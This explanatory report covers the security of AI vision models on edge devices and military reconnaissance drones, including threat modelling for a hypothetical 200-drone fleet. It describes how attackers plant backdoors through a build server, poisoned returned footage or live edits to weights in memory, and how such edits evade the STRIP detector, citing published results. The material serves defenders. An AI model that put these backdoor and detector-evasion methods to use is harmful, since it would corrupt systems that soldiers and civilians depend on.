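# Protecting AI systems on edge devices and military platforms against malware and unauthorised access

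## How AI runs on a field device, and what there is to protect

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device where the data originates, rather than in a distant data centre. The computer that runs the model is called an edge device, such as a drone, camera, vehicle or tablet. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes in its July 2026 guidance that edge AI is usually a hybrid. Organisations train the model centrally and the device makes its own decisions, but it often still depends on the cloud for new models and monitoring.

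Securing a field device that runs AI, such as a drone with a model on board, requires both AI security and embedded security, two fields that have mostly worked separately. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, observe that AI security research has concentrated on corrupted training data and deceptive inputs, while embedded security has focused on firmware, cryptographic keys and communication protocols.

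### From training pictures to a flying detector

Quantum Systems, a drone firm based in Germany, the United States and Australia, had more than 500 of its Vector reconnaissance drones in Ukraine by early 2025. The figure comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A Vector carries day-and-night cameras and a Jetson Orin, a small AI computer made by NVIDIA. It finds targets and sends their positions to heavier strike drones. Its target-recognition software was still in development at the time, so the example used here is a similar drone with a finished vehicle detector on board. The detector depends on an AI pipeline, the chain that runs from training data to the drone's actions and back through the data the drone returns.

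The process starts with training data, in this case frames of drone footage in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled its type. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (2026) that Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian state platform, holds 5 million such frames from the battlefield. CSIS reports that because volunteers and private teams helped with the labelling, the Avengers team wrote formal labelling rules and kept a separate set of test images that includes tanks in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Livingstone reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) that British companies using the platform work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. The ministry also anonymises the data and delays their release. These measures keep the data from leaking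 but do not ensure that the labels are correct.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until the boxes the model draws match those drawn by people. Ukrainian developers prefer several small models to one large one. CSIS found that small models trained for one type of footage were more accurate on that footage, ran on cheap chips and took less time to retrain.

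Engineers usually package a trained model for the drone's chip before loading it. NVIDIA supplies an optimiser, TensorRT, that speeds up a neural network, and a compiler that translates the network into a binary file for a dedicated accelerator, a circuit that does only the arithmetic of neural networks. Scaleout, a company that sells software for managing edge AI, describes a drone test in the Swedish snow at −18 °C in which TensorRT-optimised detectors running on a Jetson Orin Nano looked for launcher, command and radar vehicles. Packaging matters for security because the file on the drone differs from the one the developers trained and tested, so checking one does not verify the other.

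The packaged model is delivered to the drone by cable or over a network. CSIS reports that the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect recordings of a new weapon and then upgrades all the stations remotely. An attacker who took over the upgrade channel would also reach all the stations.

When the drone is switched on, its computer starts in stages, and NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano Boot Flow* gives their order. The first code to run is in the chip itself. It reads a stored table of the next program's size, location and fingerprint, checks the program against that table and loads it. That program sets up the memory and the main processor, and two further stages then lead to the Linux operating system. Engineers call this secure boot if each stage checks the next one's signature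 before running it.

The camera delivers frames, often 30 or more per second. This is the only stage an attacker can influence without touching any electronics, because a pattern placed in the camera's view can mislead a vision system. Preprocessing then crops and resizes each frame and rescales its pixel values to match the training images. A mistake or malicious change in the preprocessing code can ruin detection even if the model's weights are unchanged.

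During inference, the model runs on the prepared frame and produces a list of boxes, each with a vehicle type and a confidence score. The software drops every box whose score falls below a set threshold. In the action step, a reconnaissance drone may only mark the vehicle on the operator's screen and provide coordinates for the artillery. Finally, footage goes back for labelling and retraining. Avengers Labs draws most of its frames from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, and adds new ones continuously. Retraining keeps the detector current as the enemy changes its camouflage, but it also lets corrupted footage from the field affect later models.

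### What the drone carries

The weights of a small detector take up tens of megabytes at most. They sit on top of several gigabytes of other people's software, most of it from the chip maker and from open-source projects. NVIDIA's *Jetson Software Architecture* shows the layers, with the developer's own application at the top. An inventory for the example drone looks like this:

| Stored on the drone | What it does | What an attacker could want with it |
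|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts and controls the hardware | Control beneath the operating system |
| Operating system | Shares out memory, storage and devices among programs | Control over every ordinary program |
| Runtime (CUDA, TensorRT) | Loads the model and executes it | A place to intercept frames and results |
| Accelerator drivers | Pass work from the operating system to the AI hardware | Access to data on its way to the chip |
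| Model weights | Determine what the detector computes | A copy to study, or a chance to substitute another model |
| Configuration | Sets thresholds, vehicle types and network addresses | A small edit with a large effect |
| Keys | Unlock files and prove the drone's identity | A way to decrypt the model or impersonate the drone |

### Hashes, signatures, malware and access

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. Owners rarely see it and often forget to update it.

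A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight out of millions changes about half of those bits, and finding a second file with the same hash by trial would take around 2^256 attempts. The weak point is the stored hash that the model is checked against, because an attacker who can replace both will pass the check.

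A digital signature solves that problem with a pair of keys. The developer keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and shares a matching public key. Software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but cannot produce a new signature. The drone needs only the public key to check an update, so an enemy who reads the key off a captured drone still cannot sign a fake update. But an enemy who replaced it with their own public key could sign updates the drone would accept, so manufacturers anchor the key in the hardware.

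A signature proves that the holder of the signing key approved the file, but the holder can approve a bad file. Signing also leaves the model readable. Hiding the model requires encryption, which scrambles the file. The drone then has to carry or receive the key that unscrambles it, which makes that key worth stealing.

The glossary of the US standards institute NIST includes one definition of malware as "software or firmware intended to perform an unauthorized process" that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and another that adds hardware. Neither definition clearly covers a model file with altered weights, which may contain only numbers but can still stop a drone from recognising a certain type of truck. A scan only for malicious programs will miss such a file.

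Unauthorised access means that a person or program reads, uses or changes something without the owner's permission, with or without malware. In 2021 intruders got into 150,000 live cameras used by customers of Verkada, whose security cameras run AI on the device. They also obtained audio recordings, street addresses and Wi-Fi credentials. Oesch and colleagues attributed the breach to poor passwords, unencrypted customer data and weak network controls.

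### Five properties that fail separately

The drone can usefully be called "secure" only with respect to a specific property. Oesch and colleagues insist that the protection goals are independent of one another, and the example drone supports this claim.

- Secrecy of the model means that outsiders cannot read the weights. The weights can stay secret while someone edits the configuration next to them and raises the confidence threshold until the detector reports nothing. So secrecy does not give integrity.
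- Integrity of software and model means that the files are the ones the developer approved. A model can pass its check at start-up and then lie readable in memory while it runs, so integrity does not give secrecy.
- Correct execution means that the drone runs the approved model on the real frame and passes on the real result. Malware that swaps the frame before inference, or deletes a box afterwards, defeats this and leaves the stored model intact. Integrity of the file was not enough.
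- Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Some chips erase their keys when they sense tampering. That protects the model, but an attacker who can set off the alarm on purpose can also shut the device down. Here secrecy comes at the expense of availability.
- Recovery of the fleet means that the owner can cut off compromised drones and bring the others back to a known good state. Cancelling a captured drone's credentials stops it from receiving new keys and updates. It does not bring back weights that the enemy has already copied, so a fleet can recover without regaining secrecy.

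Even all five together do not guarantee that the detector's results are correct. A paint pattern on a truck's roof may fool a model that is secret, intact and correctly executed, and an officially released model may contain a backdoor, a hidden fault that only certain inputs trigger. Oesch and colleagues treat resistance to deceptive inputs as a separate goal.

### What the data centre had that the field lacks

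The building around a server provides much of its protection, but edge devices hang on poles, stand in car parks and fly over other people's land. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) notes that this physical exposure lets attackers extract keys, install malicious firmware, and make the device malfunction by manipulating its environment. What an attacker can do depends on their access and equipment, and ranges from controlling what the camera sees to opening up the chip in a laboratory.

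Field devices also have limited memory and power. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin modules have between 4 and 64 gigabytes of memory and draw between 7 and 75 watts, whereas a single data-centre accelerator can draw several hundred. The next small module, due in the first half of 2027, still has 8 gigabytes, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2* (2026). The model, the video decoder and every security program have to share that memory. Small devices can still have some protection, since checking a signature once at start-up takes very little computation. The most demanding defences are those that run during every inference, and on a drone the energy they use shortens flight time.

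Field devices are often disconnected, which is the difference from servers that people most easily underrate. An administrator can patch a server right away and watch the result, but a drone in storage gets the patch only when somebody next connects it. Sen and Dasgupta note that embedded firmware may stay unpatched for long periods while known flaws accumulate. Warnings from a device also arrive late, as do orders to stop trusting a stolen one. The owner therefore has to decide in advance what a device may keep doing while nobody can verify it.

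### What war adds

Unlike a shop camera, which may never be stolen, a military drone will sooner or later fall into the hands of an enemy with laboratories to study it. CSIS reports that adversaries can copy drone hardware within weeks, but that encrypting the onboard software slows them down much more. This finding rests on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the software in question. Oesch and colleagues make the more pessimistic assumption, which is safer for planning, that an attacker with enough resources will probably extract something from a captured device. They conclude that designers should also limit the value of what can be extracted.

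Jamming cuts the radio link and satellite navigation. The Vector navigates optically instead, and switches to another frequency when the enemy jams the first. Jamming is also a main reason for putting AI on the drone. CSIS estimates that 10 to 20 percent of drones reach their target under manual control, compared with 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. But the model matters most when jamming prevents its owner from supervising it, updating it or calling it back.

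The service lives of military platforms vary widely. A small attack drone may fly only once, after which a flaw in it matters only if the rest of the fleet shares it. An armoured vehicle may serve for thirty years. The current Jetson software is based on a 2024 release of Ubuntu Linux with five years of standard support, so a vehicle that carried it would need several changes of operating system, and probably of computer, over its service life.

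Mistakes can also kill. In early 2025 CSIS found that people still made the decisions to engage. By August 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said it was common for an unmanned system to enter an assigned area, detect a target by itself and act "in accordance with the mission logic". In *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* (2026), the ministry wrote that it wants computer vision and AI on every front-line drone. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. As human oversight decreases, an attacker who tampers with a threshold or swaps a model gains more influence over who is hit. Overly cautious defences are also dangerous, because grounding a healthy drone on a false alarm can leave the soldiers who were counting on it without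 cover.

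## Mapping the ways in and deciding which attackers to resist

A threat model is a written account of what a system has to protect, how an attacker could reach it, and which attacks its owner intends to resist. The owner should write it before choosing defences, which may otherwise guard a route that no attacker would take. For instance, encrypting a detector's weights does not stop an attacker from overwriting them through a maintenance laptop.

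This example applies the procedure to an invented fleet made up of ordinary parts. Suppose an army unit flies 200 identical reconnaissance drones, all running the same vehicle detector. Eight ground stations control 25 drones each, and technicians service the fleet with ten laptops. A build server packages the software and the model, a signing service approves the package, and an update server distributes it. Footage from the drones is sent back for labelling and used to retrain the detector.

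1. List the assets. Each drone carries firmware, model weights, configuration and keys. The fleet also depends on things that never fly, such as the labelled training frames, the signing key and the servers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises owners to record what each system does, what could happen if it fails, whether it affects physical processes and whether people can take over by hand. Owners can then rank systems as safety-critical, business-critical or operational.
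2. List the entry points. An entry point is any place where data, code, commands or a person's hands can reach an asset. A good way to find them is to draw the route the data takes and mark every crossing from one machine or owner to another. The Canadian Centre warns that many devices ship with cloud services already switched on, so it is worth checking the drawing against real network traffic.
3. State the attacker's access and budget. Oesch and colleagues count the budget in queries to the model, side-channel measurements, time, equipment and captured devices. Nobody can test the claim that "the weights are secure". A tester can check whether someone with one captured drone, a month and an ordinary electronics workshop is able to read them.
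4. Trace the consequences. Follow each entry point to the asset it reaches, then to the detector's output, then to the other 199 drones. Wherever the AI acts on physical equipment, the Canadian Centre recommends working out the worst outcome and confirming that a safe fallback exists which does not rely on the AI.
5. Choose the controls. Start with those that cut the most paths, and write down what each leaves open. Repeat the exercise when a new model, part or supplier arrives.

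### Four kinds of access

Oesch and colleagues describe four attacker profiles, ordered roughly by the access they need. An attacker with input and query access (A1) can choose what the device senses and see the outputs it normally shows. Someone who paints patterns on truck roofs and watches how the drone reacts has a weak form of this access. An attacker with software control (A2) controls an application, the operating system or a driver, outside the area the designers set apart as trusted. Malware from a maintenance laptop could give an attacker this control.

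Device capture (A3) means the attacker has the drone on a workbench. They can read its storage, try its debug port (a connector engineers use to inspect the chip), and measure its power use and radio emissions. They can also attempt some fault injection, which disturbs the chip so it skips or miscalculates a step. Laboratory access (A4) adds opening the chip's package and placing probes on the circuits inside.

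Oesch and colleagues warn that the numbered profiles are not a strict hierarchy. Two published attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, used software to cause faults through the processor's own power-management controls, without touching the hardware, so A2 access was enough for what looks like an A3 attack. Conversely, holding a drone does not automatically give control of its trusted execution environment, a processor area that the ordinary operating system cannot read or alter. A locked, captured drone may therefore yield less than malware on a running one. An A1 attacker who collects enough of the model's answers can train an imitation, however well the chip protects the original. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) blurs the categories further by counting a program on the same device as a form of physical access. A defence that stops one profile therefore needs separate testing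 against the others, including those with lower numbers.

All four profiles concern access to a device, but an attacker who corrupts a supplier's software library or steals the key that signs updates may never go near a drone. Oesch and colleagues treat these scenarios separately from the profiles because, in analysing capture, they assume that the model's owner and the release process are trustworthy. If that assumption fails, a drone that accepts only signed software will install the attacker's version, since the signature is valid. A thief with the signing key can approve files until the owner replaces the key, but still has to deliver them. An intruder on the build server does not need the key, because the owner signs and delivers the corrupted file.

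A shop camera mostly faces A1, A2 and bad suppliers, with an occasional theft. Capture is routine for the 200 drones, so the unit has to plan for A3 from the start. A4 is much harder to resist. Oesch and colleagues match eight groups of defences to the attacker profiles and credit none of them with stopping A4, which they say requires a separately justified physical protection boundary. For a fairly cheap drone, it is probably better not to resist A4 at all and to spend the money on making the contents of one drone of little use for attacking the other 199.

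### Questions about the fleet and about one device

Oesch and colleagues propose building the threat model from three questions: what an attacker can extract from one device, how that helps them attack the rest of the fleet, and how the defenders would detect and undo unauthorised changes. Suppose the unit finds that an attacker could extract the model, a maintenance password and a radio key from a captured drone, that all 200 drones share the password and the key, and that nobody would notice a changed file until the next service. The shared password and key are then the first things to fix. Giving each drone its own is easy at the factory but tedious once all 200 are in the field.

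The Canadian Centre's "1 device" exercise, published in July 2026, starts from the device's decisions. The owner picks one representative or high-impact device and answers four questions:

- Which decisions does it take without a person?
- What information feeds into those decisions?
- What follows if it breaks down or an attacker takes it over?
- What can people fall back on if the AI stops or they lose trust in it?

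The example drone decides which vehicles to report and, if it loses its radio link, where to fly. Its inputs are the camera frames, the map, the position estimate and the confidence threshold. If it fails, the artillery gets wrong coordinates or none. The fallback is an operator watching the raw video, which works only while the link is up. The exercise therefore shows that nobody can check the detector when the link is jammed.

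The answers also determine what to do next. For weak or unchecked inputs, the Centre recommends better detection, integrity controls and monitoring. If the consequences are severe and the fallback is weak, it prioritises safety mechanisms, network segmentation and human override. The confidence threshold deserves as much attention as the camera, because changing a setting can also cause harm. The Centre gives the example of raising a safety alarm's threshold from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch, which could cause harm even in a system without machine learning.

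### Catalogues of known attacks

The answers to questions like these depend on the imagination of the people giving them, so a catalogue of known attacks can help. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes one for AI systems called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). The July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS (2026) has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as initial access or exfiltration. For each tactic, it lists techniques for reaching that goal. The entry "Verify Attack" is directly relevant to fleets because it covers the case where an attacker tests an attack once and then uses it against many edge devices running the same model.

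MITRE ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label. According to its *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" and "Realized" indicate stronger evidence, up to use in real attacks. Supply-chain attacks through AI software, data and models are all "Realized", whereas those through hardware are only "Feasible". That lower label offers a military owner little reassurance, because an intelligence service that had tampered with an enemy's chips would be unlikely to disclose it.

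The catalogue is growing mostly in other areas. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project with 16 companies, five of them banks, and highlights the expanded coverage of language models and AI agents. MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary intrusions, ATT&CK, is more useful for the maintenance laptop, and many ATLAS entries link to it. ATT&CK covers office networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems. *Updates* (MITRE ATT&CK, 2026) lists attacks on US water utilities among the October additions.

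The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) from the US Department of Defense (DoD) supports decisions on whether a system may operate. It "heavily relies on ATLAS", along with expert interviews and DoD's own analysis. An appendix lists threats for each phase of a system's life, followed by security controls for the model and for the infrastructure that hosts it. It lists 23 threats for systems in use, without mentioning captured devices or debug ports. A single paragraph of general mitigation covers all 23, so a reader cannot tell which control is meant to stop which threat. DoD offers the appendix as a starting point and refers readers to ATLAS for details. Since MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and the guide dates from July 2025, a team should take its threats from the current ATLAS catalogue.

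Trying the methods on four weaknesses of the example fleet shows how differently they work:

| Weakness | Three fleet questions | One-device exercise | ATLAS | DoD guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 drones share a maintenance password | Found, by asking what one drone enables against others | Missed, because it looks at one drone | Found in general terms, as misuse of valid accounts | Found in general terms, with controls for device identity |
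| Nobody can check the detector under jamming | Missed if no one has changed anything | Found, by asking about the fallback | Missed, because it starts from attacks | Partly found, through contingency planning |
| An outside labeller mislabels trucks | Set aside as a supply-chain scenario | Easily missed, because labels are not a live input | Found, with labelling services named | Found, as manipulation of training data |
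| A laboratory reads the weights from a captured chip | Found, by asking what one drone yields | Partly found, as a compromise with no stated cause | Found as a result (full model access) | Found as a result (full model access) |

The one-device exercise is a sensible start because it needs the least preparation. The fleet questions should come next for anything deployed in large numbers. The catalogues are most useful at the end, for checking whether the finished list is missing attacks the team hadn't thought of.

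### The ways into the 200 drones

The table below gives the result for the fleet. Where an entry point matches one of the four profiles, the access column names it.

| Entry point | Access needed | Asset reached | Effect on the AI | Effect on the fleet | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's view | Presence where the drone films (A1) | Frames | Misses or mislabels vehicles | The same trick may work on all 200 | Training against deceptive inputs; a second sensor |
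| Radio link | A transmitter in range; a key for anything beyond jamming | Commands, video, reported positions | Model unchanged; results lost or forged | Drones in range; all 200 if they share a key | Authenticated link with a key per drone |
| Ground station | A login or malware on the station | Mission files, thresholds, operator's screen | Detector reports less, or the screen shows false results | The station's 25 drones | Separate accounts; signed configuration |
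| Maintenance laptop | Malware on the laptop, or its theft (leads to A2) | Files on each drone it services | Replaced model or settings | Every drone it connects to | Drones accept only signed files |
| Debug port | A drone in hand (A3) | Memory, keys, weights | Model copied or altered | One drone; all 200 if they share keys | Port locked before delivery; keys unique to each drone |
| Update server | An administrator's account | Update packages | Old or missing updates | All 200 | Signing key kept elsewhere; refusal of old versions |
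| Build server | A developer's account or a corrupted library | Software and model before signing | Any change, with a valid signature | All 200 | Independent rebuild and approval before signing |
| Returned training data | Control over what drones film, or a captured drone's login | The next model | Learns to overlook a type of vehicle | All 200 after retraining | A source record for every frame; quarantine of doubtful footage |

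Attacks on the two servers and on the training data can reach the whole fleet without anyone opening a drone. If every drone has its own keys, the debug port gives direct control of only one, though it tends to worry people more because an enemy engineer with a cable is easy to picture. Based on this table, the unit should spend first on the build server and separate keys.

The table lists each attack separately, but real attackers combine them, so the most serious entries need tracing from start to finish.

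### From the build server to every drone

This path starts with a developer's password or an open-source package that the build server downloads. MITRE ATLAS labels both the misuse of valid accounts and the compromise of AI software as "Realized", meaning that they have occurred in real attacks. Its references include a corrupted dependency in test versions of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, in December 2022.

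Once on the build server, the attacker alters the packaged model so that it fails to detect one type of launcher whenever a certain marking is in view. A manipulated model can behave normally on ordinary inputs, so the unit's acceptance test shows the usual accuracy. The signing service signs the file because it came from the build server.

Before the file was signed, a reviewer could still have found the change by comparing the file with one built on a separate machine. After signing, the altered file passes all the ordinary checks. The update server distributes it, the drones verify its signature and load it, and each drone reports the hash that the unit expects. Drones in service take the update within days, and those in storage take it when a technician next connects them. Some weeks later, 200 drones fail to detect a passing launcher that carries the right marking.

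An intruder who controlled only the update server could do less. Sen and Dasgupta warn that compromised update servers can spread malicious code widely, but here the intruder would also need the signing key, which is not stored on the server. The intruder could still withhold updates or offer old ones.

The best point to stop the attack is before the update is signed, with a second build and a second person's approval. After signing, the unit can limit the damage by sending each update to ten drones first and testing them on images with known answers. Oesch and colleagues consider such behavioural tests the main way to detect a backdoor in an official release, but note that no finite set of images can rule out an untested trigger. If the unit finds the fault, it can reissue the previous model, which needs a new version number because the drones refuse old ones.

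### From one captured drone to the other 199

If jamming brings down one drone and the enemy recovers it intact, they can use its model, its credentials and flaws in the shared software to attack the rest of the fleet.

With a copy of the model, the enemy can work out a camouflage pattern that defeats the detector and test it without sending queries that the unit might notice. If all the drones run the same model, a pattern that fools the copy is likely to fool the others too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, gave each device a slightly different version of an image classifier. Attacks built on one version succeeded against the others about 46 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for attacks built on the original model from which all the versions were made. The tests used standard image collections, so the numbers may not carry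 over to drone footage. They still suggest that varying the models helps a good deal, though attacks could succeed almost half the time, and that the original on the build server is more useful to an attacker than the copy on any drone.

The credentials let the enemy pose as the lost drone. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on groups of Raspberry Pi and Jetson boards that stood in for drones. The boards trained a shared model through federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and sends the server only changes to the model. The researchers forced a board off the network and connected an impostor with copied credentials. The server accepted the impostor because it required no other proof of identity. Forcing boards offline also lowered the shared model's final accuracy, by about 16 percentage points on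 the Raspberry Pis and 8 on the Jetsons when the boards held unequal mixes of data, and by about 7 and 2 when the data were evenly spread. Sabo and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had the credentials, and their wireless network lacked a protection that would have blocked the disconnection.

The 200 drones return footage instead of model changes, but they share the same weakness. An impostor with a lost drone's login could upload footage chosen to mislead the next round of training, and the official release process would then deliver the resulting model to every drone. Capturing one drone can therefore have the same effect as breaking into the build server. Misleading footage is hard to spot by its content because uncompromised drones over different terrain also send very different pictures. The unit needs to know which drone supplied each frame and when, so that it can discard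 everything that arrived from a drone after it was lost.

An enemy who studies the firmware may also find a flaw in the shared software that can be exploited by radio against every drone. Oesch and colleagues note that using varied models does not protect against this, and it does not help if the drones share a key either. They recommend giving each device its own credentials and limited authority, and say that no device in the field should be able to sign releases for the fleet. The unit can then cancel one drone's access without disturbing the others.

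The operator has to decide when to cancel a lost drone's access. If a drone is lost on Monday but not reported until Wednesday, its login stays open for two days. Cancelling access whenever contact drops would close that gap, but it would also lock out every drone that had only lost contact because of jamming. A workable compromise is to suspend uploads and updates when a drone goes missing, and to restore them only after it has been recovered and a technician has checked it.

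## What malware on the device can do to the AI

Suppose malware on a maintenance laptop, one of the ways into the example fleet, has copied a hostile program onto one of the 200 drones. The harm the program can do depends largely on the account it runs under. An ordinary account gives access only to the files and devices that the operating system assigns to it. The program in this example runs as root, the Linux administrator's account, which can read and change nearly everything outside a trusted execution environment.

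Malware can interfere with the AI without touching the model. It can do so at eight points on the path from the camera to the next round of training, and only two of them involve the model's weights.

### Frames and preprocessing

The camera's driver puts each frame in a buffer, an area of memory where the next program reads it. Sen and Dasgupta list altered sensor buffers among the effects of malicious firmware, and a program with root can alter them too. It could replay footage of an empty road or erase a single truck, and every check on the model's files would still pass. If the operator's video comes from the same buffer, it will show the same false picture. If the video takes a separate path, an attentive operator may notice a truck with no detection box around it. The best automatic check compares the frames with something else the malware would have to fake, such as a second camera's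 footage or the motion sensors' readings, since the picture should turn when the drone does.

Small errors are harder to catch than obvious ones such as missing trucks. A drone estimates its position by combining several uncertain readings, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that slightly biased inputs can gradually skew such an estimate without triggering an obvious alarm. Altered inputs can also shorten the flight by draining the battery. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes an attack on phone processors in which the inputs forced the AI accelerator to do arithmetic it would normally skip. Battery consumption rose by 14 to 21 percent, but the model stayed as accurate as before, so an operator would probably blame the battery.

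An attacker can tamper with preprocessing without knowing anything about the model. The same review reports an experiment in which researchers injected code that changed image parameters during preprocessing in 320 mobile apps built with ML Kit, Google's machine-learning toolkit. The attack worked in 81.56 percent of them. On the drone, a wrong scaling factor would make the detector miss vehicles or draw its boxes in the wrong place. These errors would look much like those caused by haze or poor training. Checking a signature on the preprocessing code would reveal a changed file. Because preprocessing should always turn the same picture into the same pixels, the software can also process a stored picture and check that the result exactly matches the expected output.

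### Weights and settings

Malware can edit the model file in storage even after engineers have compiled it for the device. DeepPayload, a 2021 attack, inserted hidden behaviour into finished models inside Android apps without retraining them. It succeeded in 54 of 116 apps, and the altered models recognised their trigger up to 93.5 percent of the time. The operator would see a working detector until the trigger appeared. The drone can catch the change by verifying the file's signature before loading it, unless the malware also controls the verification program. This check can't detect a malicious file that arrives with a valid signature, so the build process must prevent such files from being signed.

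When the software loads the model, it puts a second copy of the weights in working memory, and malware can change that copy without changing the file in storage. The file still matches its signature, and a restart restores the original weights. The operator sees nothing unusual, and a check on the weights can detect the change only if it reads the copy in memory.

Changing the settings takes the least skill. If malware raises the confidence threshold, the terrain looks quiet to the operator. Removing one vehicle type from the list of reportable types is even harder to notice. The Canadian Centre advises owners to treat configuration files as critical software, which means signing them, verifying the signature before loading and raising an alert when a hash changes. This is awkward for a unit that adjusts thresholds between missions, because someone has to sign each adjustment. These measures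 also don't protect the threshold once it is in memory. The drone can report the threshold it is using along with its detections, but malware with root access could falsify that report too.

### Results, logs and returned footage

After inference, malware can delete a detection box, relabel a launcher as a lorry or move a target. Changing the latitude by 0.001 degrees moves the target by about 111 metres, and the coordinates still look plausible to the operator. The ground station needs the raw frame and the drone's flight data to calculate the position itself and detect the change. It can also run its own copy of the detector on a sample of frames and compare the boxes. This comparison can also expose altered weights and thresholds, but not altered frames, because both copies would receive the same altered input.

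Malware with root access can delete or rewrite the drone's logs, which may leave a gap or a log that looks normal. The Canadian Centre recommends that devices sign their logs and store them until they can send them. Malware can still write a false entry before the drone signs it, so investigators should compare the log with records held elsewhere, such as the ground station's count of received detections.

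The last target is the footage that the drone returns for training. Malware can alter frames or withhold every frame that shows one type of launcher, and the effect appears much later in a model that all 200 drones run. Neither the operator nor a labeller would notice the tampering, because the footage that arrives looks ordinary. Withheld frames are especially hard to notice because there is no suspicious file to inspect. Comparing the number of frames from each flight with the camera's recording time would reveal missing frames, unless the malware replaces them with other footage.

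### Why altering a model is harder to spot than stopping it

If malware stops the detector, the bounding boxes disappear and a technician looks for the cause, but a model with a backdoor keeps working, and an accuracy test is unlikely to reveal it. Suppose the attacker's marking appears in one frame out of 10,000 and the altered model gets every such frame wrong. Overall accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. If a unit uses 5,000 images to test a detector that is right 95 percent of the time, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 5,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, which is some thirty times larger than the effect of the attack. The test images will probably include no marked frames, and the measured effect will then be zero.

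Nobody measures accuracy in flight, because the frames are unlabelled. The ground station can only monitor substitutes such as the number of detections, the confidence scores and the processing time per frame. The Canadian Centre suggests alerts for shifts in the distribution of outputs and for sudden changes in the inference rate. These alerts would probably catch a raised threshold over familiar terrain, but one missing launcher barely changes the quantities they track.

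Given time, analysts can usually establish what a piece of malicious code does. Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that this may be impossible for altered weights, so an owner who finds the alteration may never learn which inputs the attacker was targeting.

### Changing weights while the model runs

Costales and colleagues identified the few weights an attacker would have to change to plant a backdoor, and showed that malware could overwrite them in the memory of a running system. They assumed the attacker had root access and a copy of the model, which could have come from another unit of the same product.

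In the largest of the four networks tested, an image classifier with 45.9 million weights, the attack needed to change 1,000 weights, about 0.002 percent. The network then put 92.8 percent of pictures with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 95.0 to 92.2 percent. Changing more weights, up to 1,000 in each layer, hid the attack better. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was then 93.7 percent, and the trigger worked 98.5 percent of the time.

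A network that predicts a car's steering angle was easier to attack. Changing ten weights in each of its ten layers made it steer to the right on 99.7 percent of the pictures with the trigger, with no loss of accuracy on the others. But the measure of success was loose, because any angle within 30 degrees of the target counted, and even the unaltered network scored 33 percent.

The researchers also defeated STRIP, a runtime detector that mixes each input with random pictures and flags it if the model remains unusually confident in its answer. An attacker who knows about STRIP can choose altered weights that evade it, with some loss of accuracy. On a network that reads handwritten digits, accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.1 percent without this evasion and 97.4 percent with it.

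The assumptions about access fit the drone fairly well, because the malware has root access and a captured drone from the same fleet can supply the copy of the model. The rest of the experiment is less like field conditions. Costales and colleagues used ordinary Windows and Linux systems and tested the steering network on recorded pictures, with a trigger of 64 exact pixels, whereas a marking on a truck looks different as distance, angle and light change. TensorRT may also arrange a detector's weights differently in memory.

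A bigger doubt is why an attacker would alter the model's weights in memory, since a program with root access can delete bounding boxes with far less effort. Altering the weights makes sense mainly if the attacker expects someone to inspect the software and wants to leave it untouched.

### Flipping bits without permission to write

A program without root cannot normally write to another program's memory. An attack called Rowhammer gets around this by exploiting a weakness in memory chips. The chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells, and rapidly and repeatedly opening one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a bit flips.

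*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000 workstation model. The attacker could run ordinary programs on a card shared with the victim, and the card's error correction was off. The attack produced only eight flips in the four blocks of memory tested. One flip was enough to cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, from 80.3 percent to 0.08 percent, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Two other flips left accuracy almost unchanged.

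The flips differ in effect because of how computers store the weights. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten bits for the digits. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and dominates the rest of the calculation. The two harmless flips were in the digit bits and could change a weight by at most about 6 percent. The reported losses are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each with the flip in a different weight, though about eight attempts were enough on average.

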